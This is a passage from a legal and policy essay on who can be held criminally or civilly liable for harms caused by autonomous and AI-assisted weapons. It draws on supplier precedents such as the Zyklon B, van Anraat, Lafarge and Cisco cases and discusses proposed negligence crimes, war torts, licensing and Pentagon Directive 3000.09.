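Programmers may also be unable to control or foresee what their system does. Bo deals with this by asking whether the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and whether preventing it was part of their job. On this approach, a programmer can be responsible for a badly designed recognition algorithm. The programmer is usually not responsible if an outside firm mislabelled the training images, if jamming cut the link to the operator, or if the enemy changed tactics so much that the battlefield no longer resembled the training data. Hacking and decoys are harder cases, because a programmer should protect a weapon against attacks that are easy to predict.

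These questions also help with causation. Criminal courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. In a long chain of suppliers, everyone from the data labeller to the pilot may count as a cause under this test. Bo therefore prefers tests that limit each person's liability to dangers they created or had the job of preventing.

Bo may be too generous in assuming that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of systems that learn from raw data to have a duty to prevent their mistakes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that developers often cannot fully explain how an advanced system reached a particular output, but they can still know how often it fails. Suppose a company tests its model on 2,000 images of civilian lorries and the model classifies 60 of them as military. The developers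 cannot predict which lorry a drone will hit, but they know that the model misclassified about 3% of those in the test. If managers hide the result and deliver the system, they knowingly take a risk that the crew does not know about.

Whether that is a crime depends on the mental element, as it does for commanders. According to Bo, negligence is not enough to make a programmer guilty of a war crime, but excluding recklessness as well would rule out responsibility in most of the cases likely to arise. The ICC probably excludes recklessness, and Justice in Conflict reads the Katanga judgment as confirming this. The managers who hid the lorry test would face a greater risk of conviction in a national court that accepts recklessness.

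Prosecutors may prefer to charge the person nearest to the harm. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Accident investigators later found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. By then prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

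A weapon involves far more people than a test car does. Hundreds of labellers, researchers, testers and sensor engineers may contribute to one targeting system, and each may know only a small part of it. Bo's limit protects a junior engineer who fixed the camera software. The head of testing, the programme manager and the executive who approved delivery are more exposed to liability because their jobs required them to see how the parts worked together. Their names are often on test reports and release approvals, so a prosecutor with the company's files may find it easier to prove what they knew than one who has to reconstruct a conversation in a command post. But if one team knew about the lorries and another knew about plans to use the drone on a busy road, neither may have known enough to be guilty.

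### Charging the company

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could put a company's chief executive on trial but could not fine the company.

France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States all allow prosecutors to charge companies with crimes, while Germany treats corporate fines as an administrative matter. Under French law, a company is guilty of an offence that one of its governing bodies or representatives committed on its behalf, so the prosecutor still needs evidence of what the people at the top knew. In a 1987 banking case, an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. That approach would help in weapons cases where knowledge is divided among many employees, but American courts have disagreed about it since, and it applies to the company rather than to any of its engineers.

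A conviction also harms a large company less than it harms a person. The company can pay a fine out of profits, and its shareholders or customers may end up bearing the cost. Losing government contracts can hurt the company more, but an army that depends on its software may not want to stop buying it.

### Suppliers in court

Four cases show how courts have treated businesses whose products or money helped others commit serious abuses. The case against Cisco was a civil suit for damages.

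| Supplier | Charge or claim | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch & Stabenow | Supplying poison gas in the knowledge that it would kill camp prisoners | Death sentences for the owner and his deputy; acquittal of the technician | About a year from the last deliveries to the verdict |
| Frans van Anraat | Complicity in genocide and in war crimes | Acquittal on genocide; 16½ years in prison for war crimes | 21 years from the last sales to the final ruling |
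| Lafarge | Financing terrorism and breaching sanctions | Convictions of the company and eight people; appeals pending | Nearly ten years from the first complaint to the verdict |
| Cisco | Aiding torture and other abuses | Dismissal without a trial | 15 years from filing to the Supreme Court's ruling |

The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow sold Zyklon B, an ordinary pesticide, for ridding ships and barracks of vermin. In March 1946 a British military court had to decide whether three men from the firm knew that the SS was using it on people. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, recommended the gas to officers who were looking for a way to kill Jews. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, who ran the business when Tesch was away, and both were hanged two months later.

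The court acquitted the third man, Joachim Drosihn, who was the firm's technician. The court's legal adviser had told its members that Drosihn's knowledge would matter only if he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries. Winter reports that McFarland assumes the law of complicity would treat software developers much as it treated the suppliers of Zyklon B. That may be right for an executive who decides whom to sell to, but an engineer with no say over sales is in a position closer to Drosihn's.

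In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted three directors of the chemical company IG Farben of charges over the pesticide Zyklon B. They sat on the supervisory board of the firm that controlled its distribution, but the tribunal did not find that they had significant knowledge of how the SS was using it.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile printers use this chemical, but it is also a main ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. Dutch police arrested van Anraat in 2004. The appeal court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes, finding that he knew Iraq would turn the chemical into mustard gas and would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. He had also concealed where some shipments were going, which suggests he knew they were not meant for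 textile printing. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of a plan to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier's liability can therefore depend on what he knew about each crime, even when the same product was used in both.

In 2017 a Dutch appeal court found the timber trader Guus Kouwenhoven guilty of complicity in war crimes for supplying weapons to Charles Taylor's government in Liberia. The court held it was enough that he had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the recipients would commit such crimes. An AI company that sold targeting software to a militia notorious for war crimes might be liable under the same standard.

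The cement company Lafarge paid nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to Islamic State and two other armed groups in Syria to keep its plant at Jalabiya running. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the Paris court found that the chief executive, Bruno Lafont, approved doing business with terrorist organisations and that his deputy, Christian Herrault, led the negotiations with Islamic State. The defence said that the company was a victim of extortion. The judges replied that it could have closed the plant, and that it had gained from the arrangement through cleared roads, passes for its lorries and less competition from Turkish cement.

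The Lafarge verdict came on 13 April 2026, nearly a decade after former employees and two campaign groups filed the first complaint, according to *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria* (Bradic, 2026). Lafont received six years in prison and Herrault five. The court fined the company €1.125 million for financing terrorism, which was the legal maximum and about a fifth of what it had paid armed groups in Syria. The company and four former executives must jointly pay another €4.57 million for breaching sanctions.

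The verdict is not final because the company and all eight convicted individuals have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). An appeals court has released Lafont and Herrault after six weeks in prison, according to Global Cement (2026).

Prosecutors had an easier task with the charge of financing terrorism because they did not have to connect the payments to any particular killing. Complicity in crimes against humanity, the charge closest to what a weapons developer might face, is still under investigation. In 2021 France's highest court applied the knowledge test in that investigation, ruling that a company can be an accomplice if it knows its help will facilitate such crimes, even if it only wants to keep its business going.

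The Cisco case involved technology closer to AI. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued the American company in 2011 for helping to build a surveillance system that police used to find them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised their allegations in her dissent in the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They alleged that Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its products as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California helped to design tools that identified members from their internet use. If this is true, Cisco knew specifically what its customer intended. The case never reached trial, so no court tested the allegations.

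A district court dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used since 1980 to sue over abuses abroad. Eight of the nine justices also agreed that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover those who merely help. The ruling does not settle whether a helper's knowledge is enough or whether purpose is necessary, because the justices left that question out when they took the case in January (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026).

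Three weeks after the ruling, another contractor, CACI (2026), cited it in an appeal. CACI had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and a jury had awarded three former detainees $42 million in the case.

The ruling concerns private claims for damages and does not change criminal law. The War Crimes Act of 1996 allows American prosecutors to charge a person who aids a war crime. Since 2023 it has also covered foreigners found in the United States. Prosecutors brought their first charges under the act only in December 2023, against four Russian soldiers accused of torturing an American in Ukraine.

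### Knowing the customer

The convicted suppliers knew who their customers were and what those customers were doing. Tesch knew what the SS wanted the gas for, and van Anraat knew where his chemical would end up. Lafarge's managers negotiated with Islamic State. All of them could also have stopped supplying or paying. Pesticide, textile chemicals and money have innocent uses, but this did not protect them from conviction, so an AI company could not rely merely on the fact that its model also has civilian uses, such as writing emails.

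An engineer at a frontier lab usually knows much less about the customer. The engineer may have heard that a defence ministry uses the model, perhaps through a contractor and on a classified network that the lab cannot see into. If Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether its model played a part in the Minab strike, he knew far less than van Anraat did. An army that carries out thousands of lawful strikes and some unlawful ones is also a different kind of customer from Islamic State, and a court would want proof that the supplier knew the software would assist the unlawful strikes.

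Developers and suppliers are easier to prosecute when they know how a particular customer uses their product. A contractor's engineer may work beside a targeting team, read reports of dead civilians after each raid, and then adjust the model to propose more targets of the same kind. By the third or fourth adjustment, the engineer knows about a specific customer and a specific practice, and the case begins to resemble those that ended in convictions. A company that has received detailed evidence of war crimes from journalists or a human rights group will also find it harder to claim ignorance. The prosecution's case would be stronger still if the company had then customised the product for the unit responsible.

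When criminal liability depends on knowledge, companies have a reason not to monitor how their models are used. A lab that keeps no logs and asks no questions may be safer from prosecution than one that tracks how soldiers use its models. American law partly corrects for this by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Rome Statute has no express rule of this kind. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to download is even harder to prosecute, because it may never learn that a particular army has used it.

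### Weapons ordered by the developer's own government

Most developers of military AI work for their own government or an ally, which gives them considerable protection in American civil courts under the government-contractor defence. The defence comes from the case of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned off Virginia in 1983. His father argued that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

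The first condition may be difficult to meet for a system that learns from data. A contract might require a model to recognise 95% of tanks and leave the choice of images and training method to the company. The government would then have approved a level of performance but not the design, so a court could refuse the defence. Managers who hid the result of a test on civilian lorries would fail the third condition.

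Foreigners harmed in combat face a higher barrier. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and presented the data to the crew, much as decision-support software does now. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending towards them. Relatives of the dead sued both the United States and the companies that had helped to build Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, reasoning that neither a government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people, including civilians, against whom forces direct an authorised attack.

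Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order from a government or a superior excuses a war crime only if the accused was legally obliged to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. This defence is weaker for a civilian engineer than for a soldier, because the engineer can normally refuse a task or resign.

In practice, developers and suppliers are protected because the state that ordered the weapon also runs the prosecution service. Russian prosecutors are unlikely to charge a programmer over software that their own defence ministry commissioned, and American prosecutors have little reason to pursue a contractor for doing what the Pentagon asked. A warrant from Ukraine or the ICC might still matter more to a Russian software engineer who hopes to work abroad than to a general who never expected to leave the country.

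## Proposals for new crimes and civil liability

Existing criminal law rarely covers people who were only careless, yet carelessness will probably cause many accidents with autonomous weapons. Some lawyers propose making such carelessness a crime. Others propose copying the clauses in weapons treaties that require states to punish banned activities under their own laws, or making the state or the manufacturer pay damages even if no court convicts anyone.

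### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank fault from most to least serious, starting with intent. Next is recklessness, which means knowingly accepting a serious risk, and then negligence, which means failing to see a risk that a reasonable person in the same job would have seen. Under strict liability, which ranks lowest, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

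Suppose a company trains a drone's recognition model on 40,000 aerial photographs during a war. In 800 of them, a tractor pulling a trailer is labelled "towed artillery". An army buys the drones, and one kills four farm workers on a tractor. Liability depends on how the mistake happened and who knew about it.

| Rung | What happened at the company | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A labeller changed the labels so that drones would kill farmers | The labeller, for a war crime |
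| Recklessness | The head of testing read that one label in 50 was wrong, knew the drones would fly over farmland, and approved delivery to meet a deadline | The head of testing, in a court that accepts recklessness, but probably not at the ICC |
| Negligence | The head of testing never thought of having the labels checked | The head of testing, but only where the law punishes negligence |
| Strict liability | The company checked the labels properly and still missed the mistake | Nobody is guilty, but the state or the company pays |

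The boundary between the last two rungs depends on what a reasonable check would have found. If one label in 50 is wrong, a random check of 300 labels has only about a 0.2% chance of finding no mistakes, so a company that missed the problem almost certainly did not run such a check. If only 40 of the 40,000 labels are wrong, the same check would miss all of them about three times in four, though the farm workers might still die.

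### A crime of negligent deployment

Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new offence called "negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems". A prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. the accused had a duty of care to prevent harm from the weapon;
2. the accused breached it, for instance through poor programming, too little testing or weak supervision in the field;
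3. the breach led to unlawful harm or to a substantial risk of it;
4. a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen the danger, and the accused, with his or her own education and experience, could have done so too.

Because a substantial risk is enough, a prosecutor could charge the head of testing as soon as an inspector found the mislabelled tractors, before any drone had flown.

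The offence also covers people who never deploy anything. Vuletić includes programmers, manufacturers, contractors, officers who authorise an attack, and distributors who sell a weapon without the necessary warnings. Within a company, executives who rush a product to market, lead engineers who ignore foreseeable risks, and compliance officers who fail to raise concerns could all be guilty.

To decide what was foreseeable, judges would first ask whether the accused knew, or should have known, the system's limits. Test data and reports of failures in similar systems would be evidence of this. They would then ask whether the accused took reasonable precautions, such as human oversight or a way to shut the weapon down. Finally, they would look at how the accused responded to warning signs once the weapon was in use, which would matter for a company that kept shipping the tractor model after an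 army complained about it.

Vuletić illustrates the test with a commander who knows that a drone has trouble telling civilians from combatants, sends it out without safeguards, and does nothing when it behaves erratically. This commander is reckless, so any court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could probably convict without a new law. The example therefore does not show how the test would work for someone who never thought about the danger. Vuletić describes the mental element in one place as "knowledge or recklessness" and in another as a failure to foresee, and a legislature would have to choose between the two.

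The penalties would be prison, fines and a ban on working with such weapons, but Vuletić does not suggest a maximum prison term. Companies would face fines and restrictions on their business. An accused who had taken all reasonable steps would have a defence. There would also be a limited exception for necessary and proportionate use in an unforeseen emergency, though an army at war could describe many deployments that way.

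Vuletić would prefer to add the offence to the Rome Statute. Article 30 allows exceptions to its usual mental element, so member states could resolve the conflict, but they are less likely to want to. An amendment to the list of war crimes applies only to members that accept it, and the ICC could not try other members' nationals for the new offence. Seven-eighths of the members would have to ratify a change that let the Court try companies.

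A national law would be easier to pass, and there are some precedents for punishing negligence. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently.

Crootof nevertheless opposes the idea. The law of war accepts that attacks will kill some civilians by accident, and if every careless death were a crime, almost every commander would be a criminal. Prosecutors would then have to pick a few cases, and their choices would look political. It is also not obvious why a careless drone crew should go to prison when a careless mortar crew does not.

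The objection is strong for decisions that soldiers make in seconds under fire, but weaker for those that a head of testing has six months to make. A crime limited to testing, approval and purchase would avoid much of it. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn has suggested something similar, which he calls "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would be held responsible for failures that a proper review should have foreseen.

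Such a law would also give an army less to gain from calling a strike a mistake. *'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a 2019 American strike that killed dozens of women and children while supporting forces under attack by Islamic State. The US military's Central Command concluded that any civilian deaths "were accidental". An honest accident is currently close to a complete defence, but under a negligence law investigators would still have to ask why it happened.

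### Treaties that require punishment at home

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty requires its parties to impose criminal penalties on anyone under their jurisdiction who makes, keeps or uses anti-personnel mines. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires states to "prohibit and prevent" the development of such weapons but does not mention punishment. Many states have nonetheless passed criminal laws to comply with it.

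In the United States, a person who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helps a foreign state do so, can go to prison for life under the U.S. Code's *Biological Weapons* (2017). Britain's *Landmines Act 1998* sets a maximum of 14 years and also covers conduct abroad. The maximum for the same work is seven years under New Zealand's *Anti-Personnel Mines Prohibition Act 1998* and two years under Kenya's *Prohibition of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015).

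Under these laws, a prosecutor need only prove that the accused knowingly worked on the forbidden weapon. This avoids several problems in prosecuting developers, because the prosecutor does not have to show that anyone died, that the work took place in wartime, or that an engineer was connected to a particular attack.

Laws that make it a crime to possess a weapon depend on a clear description of that weapon. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by post in the United States, and prosecutors convicted him only of fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. Congress later made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. A similar test would be hard to apply to software, because the same model could find people in the sea for a lifeboat or in a field for an armed drone. Quantity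 would not distinguish the two uses, since each needs only one copy.

The experts' text on autonomous weapons mostly prohibits ways of using a weapon, so a state that added prison sentences to it might still have no specific weapon to forbid engineers to build. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would help, because a court could check whether a drone's list of target types included human beings.

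Penal clauses also work badly when the state itself breaks the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed thousands of scientists on a weapons programme, so it was very unlikely to prosecute them. American prosecutors have mostly used their biological weapons statute against private individuals, often people who made the poison ricin at home. Governments sometimes exempt themselves too. In the United States, making smallpox virus carries at least 25 years in prison unless the health secretary has authorised it.

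### Making the state or the company pay

A tort is a civil wrong, such as knocking someone down through careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposes an international equivalent called a "war tort", under which the state that fielded a weapon would compensate the victims. States already owe reparations for serious violations of international humanitarian law, but they often refuse to pay. The main change would be strict liability for autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to show that anybody had been careless.

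Crootof argues for strict liability because victims could almost never prove which designer or officer had failed to take care. Strict liability would also give a state a reason to use these weapons less often, since it would have to pay for every accident. Under a negligence rule, an army that took reasonable care could launch any number of drones without paying for the accidents.

This first version of the proposal, from 2016, required a violation of the law of war. A mistaken drone strike may not be a violation if the attackers took all feasible precautions. In 2022 Crootof extended war torts to lawful acts that harm civilians, and *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) sets out what a claimant would have to show and which defences a state could raise. The farm workers' families would then need to prove whose drone it was and that it killed their relatives, but would not need to prove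 anything about its training data.

*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes an insurance-like scheme with a similar result. For eighty years, American law has compensated civilian contractors hurt by the hazards of war. The scheme would extend this compensation to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations.

States have accepted strict liability before. Lee (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons War Crimes and Accountability*, approaches the problem through the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space as well as their own. A later convention makes a state that launches an object pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But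 satellites rarely hit people, and states did not agree to this rule for weapons they use deliberately.

Crootof thinks governments resist blame more than payment. In 1996 the United States, without admitting fault, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. But these payments were voluntary, and a government may want to keep deciding whom it pays rather than leave that to a court. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that policy, rather than legal doctrine, gives states their near-total immunity from such claims.

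Victims would also need a place to bring their claims. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only with their consent. Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims, but states would have to agree to that too. In December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine. Russia did not take part, and the convention did not settle where the money would come from.

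Human Rights Watch (2015) accepts that civil claims against manufacturers can compensate victims and deter some carelessness, but expects most victims to find a lawsuit too difficult. It adds that damages do not carry the stigma of a conviction. An essay on the website Rethinking SLIC points out that problems with foreseeability and causation, which already make prosecution difficult, can also block a negligence claim.

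Strict product liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, as the EU's 2024 rules on defective products already do for much civilian software. In the United States, Congress would first have to narrow the protections that courts give to military contractors. Even then, taxpayers might bear the cost, because the Pentagon can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work.

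Criminal liability for companies could help where many employees each knew only part of what was going wrong. Under Britain's corporate manslaughter law of 2007, a jury can convict a company if the way its senior managers organised the work played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty of care that caused a death. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any individual manager was guilty. However, the law is essentially limited to deaths in the United Kingdom, and it exempts combat operations.

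### Would the penalties deter anyone?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple model of deterrence in 1968. In it, a person thinking of breaking the law compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

If one offender in a hundred received a 20-year sentence, like those in the proposed US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the expected penalty would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If half received a two-year sentence, it would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 year, five times as much. Most people also care less about what happens to them far in the future. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, 20 years in prison count as about 8.5 and two years as about 1.7, so the likely short sentence weighs about ten times as much as the rare long one.

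Research on ordinary crime broadly supports this. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, and that making long sentences longer deters little additional crime. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing but much less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

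*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies on companies. It found no reliable effect from laws or punishment alone. Using several measures together, such as regular inspections, advice to the industry and penalties, worked best.

None of these reviews covers weapons. An engineer with a career and a security clearance to lose may be deterred by a smaller threat than a burglar would, but is also less likely to get caught if the evidence is secret. The closest evidence is *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), in which Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that governments killed fewer civilians after joining the Court. But governments that join may already be more inclined to restraint, and the study counted deliberate killings, which are easier to deter than accidents.

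A penalty for ignoring the labels will not deter a head of testing who never thinks about them. A negligence law has to influence an earlier decision, when the company chooses whether to set up a checking procedure. Suppose that skipping the checks lets the company deliver on time and earn €30 million. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the fine would have to exceed €600 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. If inspectors caught the company half the time, a fine of more than €60 million would be enough.

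The amount matters just as much for war torts. John Coffee, whom Crootof quotes, wrote that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". If one launch in a thousand kills a civilian by mistake, a payment of $2 million for each death adds $2,000 to the average cost of a launch, which might discourage an army from using a cheap drone. A payment of $5,000, closer to what American forces often gave families in Afghanistan, adds $5, so a war tort at that price would change very little.

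### Fair warning, junior staff and honest reports

People should be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids, and "reasonable care" is vague in a field with few agreed standards. Courts convict surgeons and drivers of gross negligence under similarly general rules, but they can compare a defendant's conduct with that of many other surgeons or drivers. A legislature could instead list specific duties, such as checking a random sample of labels and giving the buyer all test results. Engineers would then know what the law required, though the list would go out of date quickly and some companies would do only what was on it.

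Prosecutors might also blame the most junior person involved. In the tractor case that would be the labeller, who may earn a few cents a picture and have no idea what the pictures are for. Vuletić's requirement that the accused could personally have foreseen the danger would protect many such workers. Limiting the offence to people with the power to delay or stop delivery would be safer. Negligence has an advantage over recklessness as a standard, because managers could not escape liability by making sure they didn't hear about problems.

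Vuletić also worries that the threat of prison could drive skilled people out of the field. The most careful would probably leave first, since they worry most about making mistakes, and the army would still buy its drones. A defence for those who took all reasonable steps should reassure some of them, and so should a requirement to prove gross negligence. But an engineer may not want to rely on winning a trial. Nobody has measured how many would leave.

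The most serious practical danger is that people would stop reporting failures. An engineer who finds the mislabelled tractors after delivery should warn the army at once, but the warning is also evidence that somebody failed to check. Aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

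A law on autonomous weapons could bar prosecutors from using a promptly filed report against the person who made it, and make it a crime to hide a known failure. Britain's 2024 law on self-driving vehicles similarly makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drove itself. The protection for reporting should not extend to a manager who receives the report about the tractors and keeps shipping the drones. That manager now knows about the risk, so continuing to ship is reckless rather than negligent.

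## Licensing of military AI

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, usually on conditions, and the applicant has to supply the evidence. A licensing authority for military AI would try to identify defects, such as a drone mistaking tractors for artillery, before any army could buy the system.

### A licence step by step

Germany has licensed the manufacture of weapons since 1961 under its *War Weapons Control Act*. The Act is based on a clause in the German constitution about peace between nations, according to *Weapons of war*, a guide by the customs service, Zoll.

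A company in Bavaria that wants to build attack drones steered by a pilot over video needs a licence if the drones are on an official list of war weapons. According to Zoll, the list covers objects, materials and organisms that can injure people or cause damage and can serve as a means of force in a war between states. It includes guided missiles, and a drone that dives onto its target would probably count as one. Software on its own probably would not be covered. The company would therefore need a licence to build the drone, but perhaps not to send out a later update that lets the drone choose its own targets.

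The company applies to the economics ministry, which handles commercial production. It needs permission to make the drones and to hand them over to anyone else, and it can ask for a single licence or a standing one (BMWK 2024). The application covers the type and number of weapons and the people responsible for them. Even a good application does not entitle the company to a licence. The ministry must refuse if there is a danger that the weapons will be used to disturb the peace, for example in a war of aggression. It must also refuse if a licence would breach Germany's international obligations, or if it has reason to think the applicants are unreliable.

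A licence can limit what a company makes and for how long, and the ministry can add conditions later. A condition could presumably forbid the company to deliver software that selects targets. The company must keep a register of where each weapon went and report its stocks regularly. Officials can demand information, read the company's records and visit the factory.

The government can revoke a licence at any time, though the Act has no separate procedure for suspending one. It must revoke the licence if a ground for mandatory refusal becomes known and the company fails to remove it by a deadline. The company then has to make its drones unusable or transfer them to someone entitled to hold them. A company that was not at fault can claim compensation, which gives the ministry a reason to hesitate before revoking. Anyone who makes war weapons without a licence faces one to five years in prison,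 and even a careless violation can bring up to two years.

The ministry gets much of its information from the applicant. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees of the gunmaker Heckler & Koch over rifles sold to Mexico. The company had obtained the licences with false statements about which Mexican states would receive the guns.

### Testing a weapon that picks targets

When German officials license weapons, they mainly look at who makes them and where they will go. To license an autonomous weapon, they would also have to judge how well it chooses targets, which takes a great deal of testing. Suppose the licence requires that a drone mistake no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. A drone with five times that error rate would still have about a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. Officials would need roughly 3,000 trials without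 a mistake to be 95% confident that the drone met the standard. They would also need to run trials in snow, smoke and poor light, because a drone that does well in sunshine may do badly in those conditions.

The results apply only to the version that the officials tested. An army at war will not wait months for a new licence each time the drone maker changes its software. But if updates need no approval, the licence soon covers a program that no official has examined. American law has allowed a compromise for medical devices since 2022. Regulators can approve a plan for specified future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. A drone licence could similarly give advance approval to updates that counter jamming but require fresh approval for a new type of target.

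### Directive 3000.09

The United States has no licence specifically for autonomous weapons. Companies that make "destructive devices", which include missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive, need a federal firearms licence, but the officials who grant it check the applicant and the premises, not targeting software. Software needs an "authorization to operate" before it can run on a Pentagon network, but that decision mostly concerns security against hackers.

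The closest thing to a licence is the review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 revision, a military service that wants an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before it fields the weapon. Two of the three are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

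These officials check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The service must also show that the weapon has been tested realistically and reviewed by lawyers.

The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. It exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists a provision on waivers among the most important AI provisions in the 2026 defence act.

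For Pentagon programmes, the directive includes a trigger for review, a burden of proof and a decision that can go against the applicant. It has no outside inspector or penalties of its own, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress. It does not apply to companies that build autonomous drones for foreign armies, and its senior review does not cover software that only recommends targets to an analyst. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan that would start to fill this last gap by requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines for such software.

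### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and switch to manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

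The records could help a court as much as the Pentagon. If the rule covered the software used in a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use the records to compare what the software proposed with what each officer saw.

The draft also prohibits some uses outright. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It could still help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also wanted to ban. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the military also could not use AI to track or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

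The word "appropriate" is important, but the Pentagon has never clearly defined it. The draft gives more detail on it than the directive does, but largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that treated some controls as temporary. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a memo on that bill called for human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The draft is not meant to keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

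The Coons–Reed draft, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), requires the secretary of defense to ensure human judgment. Published accounts of the draft mention no fine or prison sentence. If the Pentagon fielded a drone without testing it, Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, but prosecutors could not charge anyone under these rules.

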